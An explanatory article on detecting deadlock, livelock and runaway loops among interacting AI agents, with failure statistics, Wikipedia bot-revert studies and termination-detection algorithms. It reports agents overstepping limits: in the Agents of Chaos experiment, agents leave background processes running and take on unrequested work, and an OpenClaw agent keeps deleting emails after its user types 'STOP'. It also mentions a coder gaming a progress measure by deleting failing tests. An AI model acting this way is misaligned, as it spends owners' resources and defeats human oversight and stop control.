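# Detecting runaway loops and livelock among interacting AI agents

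## Deadlock, livelock and runaway loops

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, where they message each other, hand each other work and wait for each other's results. Such groups can fail for reasons that have little to do with how capable each agent is. Two agents may wait forever for each other, keep each other busy without making progress, or set off activity that grows until someone notices the cost. Computer scientists have studied such states in operating systems and computer networks since at least the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields. The practical problem for an overseer (a person or another program) is how to recognise these states from outside, either while the agents run or before anyone deploys them.

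### How agents run and interact

An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model a text containing the task and a list of tools, such as running a command or reading a file. When the model asks to use a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer instead of a request. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write the output at step t as oₜ = M(hₜ), where M is the model, treated as a black box, and hₜ = (i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₜ) is the history of all inputs and outputs so far.

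The model keeps nothing between calls and works only from what the program sends it. If the program shortens the history, the agent may redo finished work because it has no record of having done it. Shortening is common. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, used in the experiments in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), summarises tool results that exceed the model's limit.

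Agents affect each other through messages, delegation and shared files. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes several multi-agent designs. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, agents converse in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other helping to carry them out, until either writes an agreed marker that ends the exchange. In HyperAgent, a planner splits a job into subtasks and queues them for other agents, which work in parallel. Agents that share files can affect each other without exchanging messages, as when one overwrites what another has just read.

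### A coder and a reviewer

Suppose one agent, a coder, writes a program and another, a reviewer, checks it. If all goes well, the coder sends a draft, the reviewer asks for a correction, the coder makes it and the reviewer approves. The system has then terminated normally, with both agents idle and no messages in transit.

Now suppose the coder has locked the source file and needs the test file, while the reviewer has locked the test file and needs the source file. If neither releases its lock, they are in a *deadlock*, a state in which each member of a group waits for another member and none can ever proceed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) restates four conditions for deadlock that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971: each resource serves one user at a time, users keep what they have while they wait for more, nobody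 can take a resource away by force, and the users wait for one another in a circle. This kind of deadlock cannot occur unless all four conditions hold. Agents can also deadlock without locks. If the coder's draft gets lost on the way to the reviewer, the coder waits for comments while the reviewer waits for the draft.

In a *livelock*, by contrast, the participants stay active but none makes progress towards its goal. For example, the reviewer asks for shorter variable names, the coder shortens them, the reviewer finds the short names unclear, and the coder lengthens them again. In Müller's warehouse example, two machines approach the same shelf, each backs off to let the other pass, and both try again. Language models did much the same in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024), where they steered several agents across a grid to their destinations.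 Agents that began to oscillate in one area accounted for 77% of the failures.

Oscillation is only the most visible form of livelock. Müller points out that agents can go through one evasive manoeuvre after another without ever returning to an earlier state. The reviewer might raise a new objection every round, and the coder might answer each one with a new draft that nobody ever merges. Defining livelock as a repeated state is therefore convenient for software but covers only some cases.

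A *runaway loop* is a cycle of activity with no effective bound, whose cost or effects keep accumulating. It overlaps with livelock, but a runaway loop can make progress. Suppose the reviewer approves every draft but suggests one more feature, which the coder then builds. Each agent does its job and each round adds a feature, but nothing makes the loop stop, so the program and the bill keep growing. If each round is also larger than the last, the loop is an *escalation*. For example, if a reviewer opens two new tickets for every fix, one ticket becomes 1,024 after ten rounds.

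### What stays true once it is true

For an overseer, the most useful difference between these states is whether they persist once reached. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, call a condition on the state of a whole system *stable* if, once it holds, it also holds in every state the system can reach from there. Termination is their first example, because if every process is idle and no message is in transit, nothing can start any process working again. Deadlock is another, because every member of the group waits for something that only another waiting member could provide.

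Because a deadlock is stable, an overseer can detect it even if collecting reports from all the agents takes ten minutes. A deadlock that existed when the collection began will still exist when it ends, so the only loss is the delay. However, as Chandy and Lamport note, a deadlock is strictly stable only as long as nothing breaks it. An operator can break it by restarting the reviewer, as can a rule that makes the coder give up waiting after five minutes.

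Unlike deadlock, livelock cannot be identified from a single snapshot. A snapshot taken at any point in the dispute over variable names shows a draft with short names and a complaint on its way to the coder. A healthy review passes through the same state one round before the reviewer approves. The dispute is a livelock because approval never comes, which depends on the whole history, including the part that has not happened yet.

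Some useless activity is plainly detectable. Chandy and Lamport describe distributed algorithms that work in phases, where at the end of a phase the system "cycles endlessly and uselessly" until something detects this and starts the next one. They rightly treat this as a stable property, since the rules of such an algorithm leave no way for anything new to happen. The same is rarely true of agents. A language model normally picks its output at random, weighted by how likely each possibility is, so "approved" almost always has some small chance of coming next.

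### Why no log proves a livelock

Alpern and Schneider gave the underlying distinction its standard form. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), by Alpern and Schneider, an execution is an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops simply repeats its last state), and a property is a set of executions. Informally, a *safety* property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that some good thing eventually does. The exact definitions turn on what a finite beginning can settle:

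- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning after which no continuation at all could bring it back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and it is beyond remedy.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ belongs to P. Whatever has happened so far, the good thing may still come.

On this account, freedom from deadlock is a safety property, while termination and freedom from starvation are liveness properties. Freedom from starvation requires that a process make progress infinitely often. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the coder and the reviewer finish, and the program is correct" combines the safety property that they never finish with a wrong program and the liveness property that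 they finish.

For livelock, this means that no finite log is enough to refute the property P, "the reviewer eventually approves". Let α be any finite log without an approval, and let β be a continuation that begins with one. Then αβ belongs to P, so P cannot be refuted from α, however long α is.

Software that monitors agents has the same limitation. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a monitor can return one of three verdicts on a rule: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. One of their examples is a business rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. A company complies with this rule whether it pays at once or months later. For the rule "the reviewer eventually approves", a monitor can report "satisfied" once the reviewer approves. Until then it can only report "neither yet", and it can never report "violated".

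A detector that has to raise an alarm during the run must therefore check for a lack of progress within some bound. "The reviewer approves within twenty rounds" is a safety property, because after twenty rounds without approval no continuation can satisfy it. The detector can identify that violation with certainty, but the violation doesn't show that the agents would never have agreed. A pair that would have agreed in round twenty-one sets off a false alarm, while a pair that was never going to agree uses up all twenty rounds before the alarm is raised. Raising the bound reduces false alarms but lets pairs that will never agree run longer before they are detected.

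Jha and colleagues built such a bound into EoG, their system for finding the cause of faults in computer services. EoG goes from service to service and asks a model to label each one as a cause, a symptom or healthy. When a label changes, EoG rechecks the neighbouring services, so two neighbours with conflicting evidence could keep reversing each other's labels. EoG counts the reversals, and when they pass a threshold it fixes the label at "defer", meaning that the evidence is inconclusive. By default, it also visits no service more than five times. These limits guarantee that the investigation ends, but not that the diagnosis is right.

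An overseer can detect livelock better in some cases by studying the agents' programs as well as their logs, but no method works in every case. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. Suppose a perfect livelock detector monitored a coder that runs an arbitrary program and submits its work when that program finishes. The coder makes progress if and only if the program stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This case is realistic because running arbitrary programs is a large part of what coding agents do.

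In theory, the finite memory of real computers removes the obstacle. A deterministic machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so one could detect a loop by waiting for a repeated state. This is impractical because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits, and an agent's history alone usually takes up far more than a kilobyte. A repeat of the agent's state also would not prove that it will loop forever, since the model may produce a different output the second time, and the files, websites and people the agent deals with may have changed.

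Detectors therefore use bounds, and a bound on progress requires someone to choose a *progress measure*, a quantity or event that the overseer accepts as evidence that work is advancing. Counting messages doesn't work because a livelock also produces many of them. The reviewer's approval is unambiguous but may come only once a day. The share of tests passed changes more often, but it stays flat during useful code clean-up, and a coder can raise it by deleting failing tests.

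### How often agents repeat themselves

The most widely used figures come from Cemri and colleagues, in the October 2025 version of their paper. Six experts first read 150 records of agent teams from five systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and drew up a list of fourteen kinds of failure called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators then labelled 15 of the records over three rounds, revising the definitions until they agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of 1,642 records from seven systems. Against human labels, it scored a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of its own labels had no match in theirs.

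Two of the fourteen kinds matter here. *Step repetition*, where agents needlessly redo completed steps, accounts for 15.7% of the failures, the largest share of any kind. *Unawareness of termination conditions*, where agents do not recognise that they should stop, accounts for 12.4%. The fourteen shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures that the labelling found, rather than of runs. Jha and colleagues print the same percentages as if they came from their own experiments, but figures that agree almost to the decimal across different systems are surely a reprint and not a second measurement.

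The models Cemri and colleagues ran are now old. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, were all released between 2023 and early 2025. The mix of systems is also uneven, and a different mix would have given a different percentage. AG2, used here mostly for agents discussing mathematics problems, supplied 597 of the 1,642 records, while HyperAgent and OpenManus, the two systems they single out for step repetition, supplied 30 each. In a smaller comparison, *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) attributes 17.24% of failures in one system to the limit on rounds, 5.26% in another and none in a third.

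Later work has also identified gaps in MAST. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. Most MAST records are conversations, so they provide little evidence about agents that conflict over shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) ran a detector for one such conflict on 600 of the records and found none. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) claims that step repetition does not arise when each agent keeps its own separate context. That seems too strong, because a coder and a reviewer with separate memories can argue over variable names for as long as agents that share a memory, even if the argument no longer fits MAST's definition.

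A more serious problem with using repetition as a warning sign is that successful runs often repeat steps too. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same labels to 310 runs in which an agent had to diagnose faults in computer services, using three models from the second half of 2025. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. With Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the three, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so a repeated step was, if anything, a mildly good sign. By contrast, Sebin and colleagues class unawareness of termination conditions among the failures from which a run typically does not recover.

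Sebin and colleagues suggest that successful agents may repeat themselves so much because they query the same metric several times to see whether a service is stabilising. That is a good reason on a live system, but it can't explain the repetition that Jha and colleagues describe. Their agents worked on the same benchmark with the same models but read from a fixed snapshot of the data, so repeating a query returned the same result. Jha and colleagues looked for useful re-analysis and found none; most of the repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent issued again without correcting them. Some of the repetition in successful runs may therefore be waste that did no lasting harm.

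Which explanation is right makes little difference for a detector. Sebin and colleagues recommend placing explicit stop conditions and detectors for repeated tool calls outside the model. Their findings directly support the stop conditions but are harder to reconcile with the repetition detectors, because a detector that fired at the first repeated step would have interrupted nine out of ten of Kimi-K2's successes.

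## Two chat agents and Wikipedia's bots: when repetition is mistaken for a loop

People who watch agents can mistake repetition for a loop, just as a repetition detector can. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a two-week experiment in February 2026, in which twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, email, stored notes and a computer's command line. Two of them, Ash and Flux, had the same owner, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. When the two kept replying to each other, their owner panicked and shut Flux down. They were not in a loop, because a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting them to write more.

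Discord shows who wrote each message, so counting the messages since the last human one would have shown that the agents were not in a loop, because that count never rose above a handful. A count of all messages would not have helped, because it keeps climbing whether or not there is a loop. Shapira and colleagues call the shutdown an overreaction. It probably did little harm, since Flux took part in the tests they designed afterwards.

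### Four attempts to cause a real loop

The team then tried to produce on purpose what the owner thought had happened. In each of four attempts, a researcher who did not own the agents gave them instructions through Discord.

The researcher began by asking Ash to search for files with recent changes, and to repeat the search until no new changes turned up. The first search turned up a single file, which a scheduled job had updated. Ash checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, then reported that the file system was stable and stopped. The request included a stopping condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

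The researcher next tried to trap Ash in a loop by asking it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file for changes, so that every check would change the file. An agent that did the updates and checks itself would never finish. Ash instead wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition, so both kept running after Ash had replied. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both programs running and offered to build a bigger version.

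In the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mix-up correctly but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the exchange without help. Of the four attempts, this one came closest to a livelock, because Flux was trying to compare notes with a copy that did not exist.

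Finally, the researcher told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Each reply therefore required another, and the instructions gave neither agent a point at which to stop. The opening question was about how agents coordinate, and the agents went on to design a coordination protocol together. They turned it into a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load later. Flux also scheduled a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

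### Nine days or one hour

In the February version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that this relay had gone on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word). Together, the two agents used roughly 6,700 tokens a day, or 5,000 words, which is fewer than five tokens a minute. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the nine days would have cost 60 cents.

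The nine-day figure was a mistake. In a later version on the project's website, Shapira and colleagues say the relay lasted about one hour, on 8 February, before the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. They also dropped the token figure. On the site's front page, they explain that they had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compare the paper with the raw logs, which is presumably how they found the error. They also give the study's end date there as 17 February, exactly nine days after the relay, so they may have originally counted the time since the relay began rather than the time the agents spent talking.

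In the February version, the relay ran for over a week until the owner intervened, which suggests that agents whose instructions never allow them to stop will continue until somebody stops them. In the corrected version, the two agents stopped on their own within about an hour, despite those instructions. If they used all 60,000 tokens in that hour, they used them 216 times as fast as the first version implied, and an alarm on tokens used per minute might have gone off at that rate but not at the slower one. It is unclear whether the jobs the agents stopped included Flux's open-ended job for checking messages.

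The relay was not a livelock, because each reply did what the researcher had asked for and the agents produced something along the way. The instructions set no limit, so on paper it was a runaway loop, but in practice it ended after an hour. Whether it was a waste depends on whose goals count. The researcher wanted to see whether the agents would loop, while the owner, whose resources they were using, had not asked for a coordination protocol. "Unrequested work" seems the best description. Looking for repetition is a poor way to detect such work, because a conversation that develops into a project doesn't repeat itself. An overseer would need to know who had asked for the work and whether that person was entitled to spend the owner's money.

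The web version also describes a simpler loop. Shapira and colleagues had told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had specified when an email counted as dealt with. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Repetition is good evidence of a fault here, since a second answer to the same email rarely helps anyone when the sender has written nothing new. But a detector has to match each reply to the email it answers, because an agent that sends forty replies to forty people is working normally.

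### Counting reverts on Wikipedia

That experiment was designed to show that failures were possible, so it provides no estimate of how often apparent loops are real. Wikipedia's bots, which are programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically, provide a much larger sample. The bots in the two studies below followed fixed rules rather than using language models.

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) analysed all the edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010. They measured disagreement by counting *reverts*, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article. They computed a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the full text after every edit, and a repeated hash meant that somebody had restored an old version. They counted the editor whose change came directly after the restored version as the one reverted. This method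 works in any language and on any subject because it doesn't depend on what the edits mean.

Over ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. The figure for bots was 24 in the German edition and 185 in the Portuguese. Pairs of bots also traded reverts more evenly and more slowly than pairs of people did, typically with about a month between reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", which wastes resources and can lead to deadlock over an article.

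The researchers were more careful than their title suggests. They note that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits, so 105 against 3 does not show that bots fight more. They also found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintain links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database, Wikidata, in 2013, and the researchers believed that the conflict had since ended, but they still assumed there had been one.

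### What the edits were for

Later that year, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis on seven language editions, with data up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles, and concluded that the great majority were routine maintenance.

Their most striking example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in twenty days of March 2013. Addbot was removing links that the move to Wikidata had made redundant. The volunteers who vet new bots had approved the task, and the bot completed it without major objections. Judged only by number of reverts, though, this would be the worst bot fight ever recorded. Tsvetkova and colleagues' data end too early to include Addbot, but their method would have counted each revert as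 a sign of disagreement.

The press had reported another case as an example of bots fighting. When an editor renames a Wikipedia article, pages that forward readers to the old title now lead to another forwarding page, and bots repair the chain by changing A → B → C into A → C. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated one of the forwarding pages. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the page again. The second update restored the page's earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert. But both bots ran the same code for the same purpose, and the only disagreement was between the human editors, over the spacing in the title.

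To find out how typical such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker measured how long each edit lasted before another bot undid it. The median was 62 days across the seven editions and 138 days in the English edition. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never responded with a revert of its own on the same article.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that bots trade reverts evenly, but the two studies measured different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues defined the reciprocity of a pair of editors i and j as

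reciprocity = (number of turning points) / (rᵢ + rⱼ − 1),

where rᵢ is the number of times i reverted j, rⱼ is the number of times j reverted i, and a turning point is a revert by one followed by a revert by the other. Nothing in the formula requires the reverts to concern the same article. Suppose two link-repairing bots take turns to revert each other six times, on six different articles. There are five turning points, so their reciprocity is 5 / (3 + 3 − 1) = 1, the highest possible score, although neither bot ever went back to an article to insist on its own version. Geiger and Halfaker counted reverts separately for each article, which is the right unit if the question is whether two bots are stuck. The two studies also covered different years and languages, which may explain some of the gap.

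Edit summaries, which the first study had not used, did most to settle the question. Editors can attach a short summary to each edit, and English Wikipedia requires bots to leave one that describes their task. Geiger and Halfaker wrote more than 60 text patterns to sort the reverts by these summaries, and checked random samples against the changes themselves. They also read approval requests and discussion pages, and talked to some of the people involved. Repairs to forwarding pages and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts in articles, and at most 4%, came from bots contesting an article's content.

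One study of Wikipedia's bots found 54,946 reverts between bots on a single non-article page, where some bots report suspected vandals and others remove the reports once an administrator has decided each case. Each removal can return the page to an earlier state. Agents that fill and empty a shared to-do list would produce the same pattern, so a detector that treats any repeated state as a loop would raise a false alarm whenever they cleared the list.

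Some of the bot fights were real. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematics articles, wrote its links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened. The two reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made 41 reverts on one article in four days, and 396 across 15 pages. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference, which AnomieBOT then restored. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described its edits as rescuing sources, so anyone who relied on the summaries alone would have mistaken the fight for maintenance. It stood out because the same two bots kept undoing each other's edits on the same pages within days.

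Geiger and Halfaker had both contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they were not neutral observers. They published their code and samples, though, so others can check the classification. They argue that Wikipedia handles bot fights well because its editors had already resolved every real fight the two researchers found. This argument is less convincing, because they identified fights partly from the discussions that followed when somebody noticed one, and so may have missed fights that nobody noticed.

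Their counts also show how well a detector would do using behaviour alone. They selected the 30,642 reverts that looked most like fights, where the same two bots had more than one revert on the same article and the revert came within 180 days of the edit. Only 3,007 of these either were known fights, mentioned reverting in their summaries, or fitted no known category. Even if all 3,007 belonged to real fights, a detector that flagged all 30,642 would be wrong about nine times in ten.

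### One real alarm in twenty-two

Most of an accurate detector's alarms can still be false if the event it detects is rare. This is well known in computer security, where Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still doesn't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats Axelsson's warning that, at realistic volumes of network traffic, a false alarm rate of 1% produces thousands of false alarms a day.

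Part of the trouble is that the usual measure, the *false-positive rate*, sounds like the probability that an alarm is false. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines it as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion. An overseer who has just received an alarm needs to know the probability that it is real, which also depends on the *base rate*, or how common the problem is.

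Here is an invented example. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 gets into a loop, and a detector catches 95% of the loops but also wrongly flags 2% of all other runs. In 100,000 runs, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that loop | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other runs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, which is about 1 in 22. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

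P(loop | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045.

Catching more loops would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 1 alarm in 21 would be real. Cutting its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would make nearly half of its alarms real. The base rate matters just as much. In a badly built system where 1 run in 20 loops, about 71% of the original detector's alarms would be real, so a vendor's test on mostly broken runs is a poor guide to how the detector will perform where most runs are healthy.

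An overseer can't simply look up the base rate for a given group of agents, or get it from the shares of failures that Cemri and colleagues report. The false-positive rate also depends on the agents. For Kimi-K2, Sebin and colleagues' figures imply a rate of around 90% for a detector that flags any repeated step. At the base rate in the example, only about 1 in 950 alarms would then be real, so the overseer would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

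The calculation also assumes one verdict per run, but a detector that works during the run may check after every step. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one over 50 checks. Real checks are not independent, because a run that looks suspicious at step 20 probably still does at step 21, so the true figure would be lower. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each step or to the whole run.

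### Stopping good work or missing a loop

How many false alarms an overseer should accept depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *A Survey on Security Metrics* counts the cost of running a detector and the damage from the intrusions it misses. A loop detector that stops runs automatically has a further cost, which is the good work it interrupts. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that stopping a real loop prevents, and W the loss from stopping a healthy run. Stopping at every alarm pays off if

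p × L > (1 − p) × W.

In the invented example, this means L must be at least 21 times W. If restarting a healthy run costs $5, automatic stopping makes sense only when the average loop would otherwise waste more than about $105. The relay between Ash and Flux would have wasted far less than that, even if it had lasted nine days. Mathbot and FrescoBot wasted only a few dozen edits in two and a half years. At its average pace, Addbot would have reached a thousand reverts on its first day, so a rule that blocked any bot with that many would have left the other 99% of an approved job undone.

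A missed loop can do far more harm when each round is destructive. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces one user's account of an OpenClaw agent that was deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm the user asked what was going on, and by 6:03 the user was writing "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. The user couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. A detector that checks for lack of progress would have missed this, because every round got the agent closer to an empty inbox. The user needed a stop control that worked immediately, whether or not the agent was in a loop.

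Pausing a run usually does less harm than ending it, since the agent can resume if the alarm proves false. If a person needs five minutes to check each paused run, finding one real loop in 22 alarms takes nearly two hours. That time is well spent if the loop would have cost thousands of dollars, but not if it would have cost 60 cents. Someone who has dismissed twenty false alarms in a row may also not look closely at the next. In a group, pausing one agent can hold up others that are waiting for it.

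A second automatic check can remove many of the false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose it also catches 95% of loops and wrongly flags 2% of healthy runs. It would keep about 90 of the real alarms and 40 of the false ones from the 2,093 in the example, so about 69% of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, so it needs different evidence. Recounting the same repeated messages with a higher threshold would mostly flag the same healthy runs. Geiger and Halfaker got their results by looking at edit summaries and approval records as well as the pattern of reverts. For Ash and Flux, the names next to the messages would have been enough evidence for the second check.

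## Detecting that delegated work has finished: the Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm

An orchestrator (an agent or program that hands tasks to other agents and collects their results) can determine exactly whether its agents have finished, though deciding whether they are stuck often takes judgement. It must confirm that they have finished before it delivers a result or frees the files they were using. The agents have finished if every process is idle and no message is in transit, provided that two assumptions stated in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) hold: only an active process can send messages, and an idle process becomes active only when it receives one.

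The condition about messages is easy to overlook. Suppose an orchestrator asks its agents one by one whether they are idle. The coder answers yes. The reviewer then sends the coder a list of corrections, goes idle, and also answers yes. Both answers were true when given, but the coder is now working on the corrections. Asking both agents at the same instant would not solve this, because the corrections might still be in transit. The delay can also be long. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a system for running agents, messages to an inactive agent wait in a queue until it becomes active again.

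Acknowledging every message isn't enough to detect that all the work has finished. Suppose an agent that is idle and has received all its acknowledgements asks the others in turn whether the same is true of them. The lecture slides *Termination detection* explain how this goes wrong. An agent that hasn't been asked yet can wake one that has already answered, receive its acknowledgement and go idle before its own turn. Every agent has then answered yes, but the one that was woken is still working.

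### Counting unacknowledged messages

Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980. Nissim Francez independently published another that year, but it had to freeze the work while it checked. The Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm runs alongside the work without pausing it. It applies to work that starts from one process, such as an orchestrator, and spreads through messages. The processes involved at any moment form a tree with the orchestrator at its root, and each one keeps a counter of the messages it has sent and not yet had acknowledged. The rules are:

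1. When a process sends a message, it adds 1 to its counter. When it receives an acknowledgement, it subtracts 1.
2. When a process outside the tree receives a message, it joins the tree with the sender as its parent. It does not acknowledge this message yet.
3. When a process already in the tree receives a message, it acknowledges it immediately.
4. When a process other than the orchestrator is idle and its counter is zero, it acknowledges the message that brought it into the tree and leaves. It can join again later, under a different parent.
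5. When the orchestrator is idle and its counter is zero, the work has finished.

In this example, an orchestrator, a coder, a reviewer and a tester exchange five messages, m1 to m5. The columns on the right give each agent's counter, and a dash means the agent is outside the tree.

| Step | Event | Orchestrator | Coder | Reviewer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator sends m1 to the coder and m2 to the reviewer, then goes idle | 2 | – | – | – |
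| 2 | Coder and reviewer receive their tasks and join under the orchestrator | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | Coder sends m3 to the tester, reviewer sends m4 to the coder, and both go idle | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | Tester receives m3 and joins under the coder | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Coder receives m4, acknowledges it immediately and resumes work | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Reviewer acknowledges m2 and leaves | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
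| 7 | Tester sends m5 to the reviewer and goes idle; reviewer joins under the tester | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Reviewer finishes, acknowledges m5 and leaves | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 9 | Tester acknowledges m3 and leaves | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 10 | Coder, idle again, acknowledges m1 and leaves | 0 | – | – | – |

After step 3 all four are idle but m3 and m4 are still in transit, so a check for idleness would wrongly report that the work had finished. The algorithm avoids this error because the orchestrator's counter is still 2. It also handles the reviewer leaving the tree at step 6 and rejoining at step 7 with the tester as its parent.

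### Why it is correct and what it costs

If the orchestrator is idle and its counter is zero, the tester cannot still be working. A working tester would still be in the tree, and its parent's counter would still include the message that brought it in, so the parent could not have left either. Each process joined under one that was already in the tree, so the same reasoning applies to every ancestor up to the orchestrator, whose counter would have to be at least 1. No message can be in transit either, because its sender would have to stay in the tree until the acknowledgement arrived, and the orchestrator's counter would again be at least 1.

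The algorithm also always detects that the work has finished. Once all work has stopped and the remaining acknowledgements have arrived, any process without children has a counter of zero and leaves the tree. Its parent can then leave, and the tree shrinks until only the orchestrator remains. In *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1982) proved both this guarantee and the one against reporting too early for a harder setting, in which a message passes only when sender and receiver are both ready.

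The algorithm needs one acknowledgement per message, because every message raises a counter and only an acknowledgement lowers it again. Matocha and Camp cite a 1986 proof by Chandy and Misra that if messages can take any length of time to arrive, the number of extra messages any algorithm needs in the worst case must grow at least in proportion to the number of ordinary ones. Intuitively, this is because any message might set an idle process working again. Many other methods repeatedly send a query round all the processes, and may need a full round for every message. For ten agents that exchange 500 messages, that could mean 5,000 extra messages instead of 500.

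If the program that runs each agent sends the acknowledgements, 500 of them add almost no overhead, since each is a few bytes and requires no model call. Having the models write them would be a bad idea because it would add as many as 500 model calls, and a single omitted acknowledgement would keep the orchestrator waiting forever.

### Two alternatives: a token and a weight

Safra's algorithm replaces the acknowledgements with a token, a small message that travels round all the processes in a fixed ring. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) describes how it works. Each process counts the messages it has sent minus those it has received. When the token arrives, the process waits until it is idle, adds its count to the token's total, resets its own count to zero and passes the token on. A total of zero at the end of a round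 suggests that no messages are in transit, but it can be a coincidence. Suppose the token has passed the coder and is waiting at the reviewer. The reviewer sends the coder a message and goes idle. The coder wakes up and sends a message to the tester, which handles it and goes idle. The token then collects +1 from the reviewer and −1 from the tester, giving zero, while the coder may still be working. To prevent this mistake, a process turns black when it receives a message. When the token next visits, the token turns black and the process turns white again. If the token comes back black or with a total other than zero, the first process sends out a fresh white one. Otherwise, once the first process is idle, it announces that the work has finished. Because the token moves only between idle processes, it adds little traffic when they stay busy for long periods, which suits agents that work for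 many minutes at a time.

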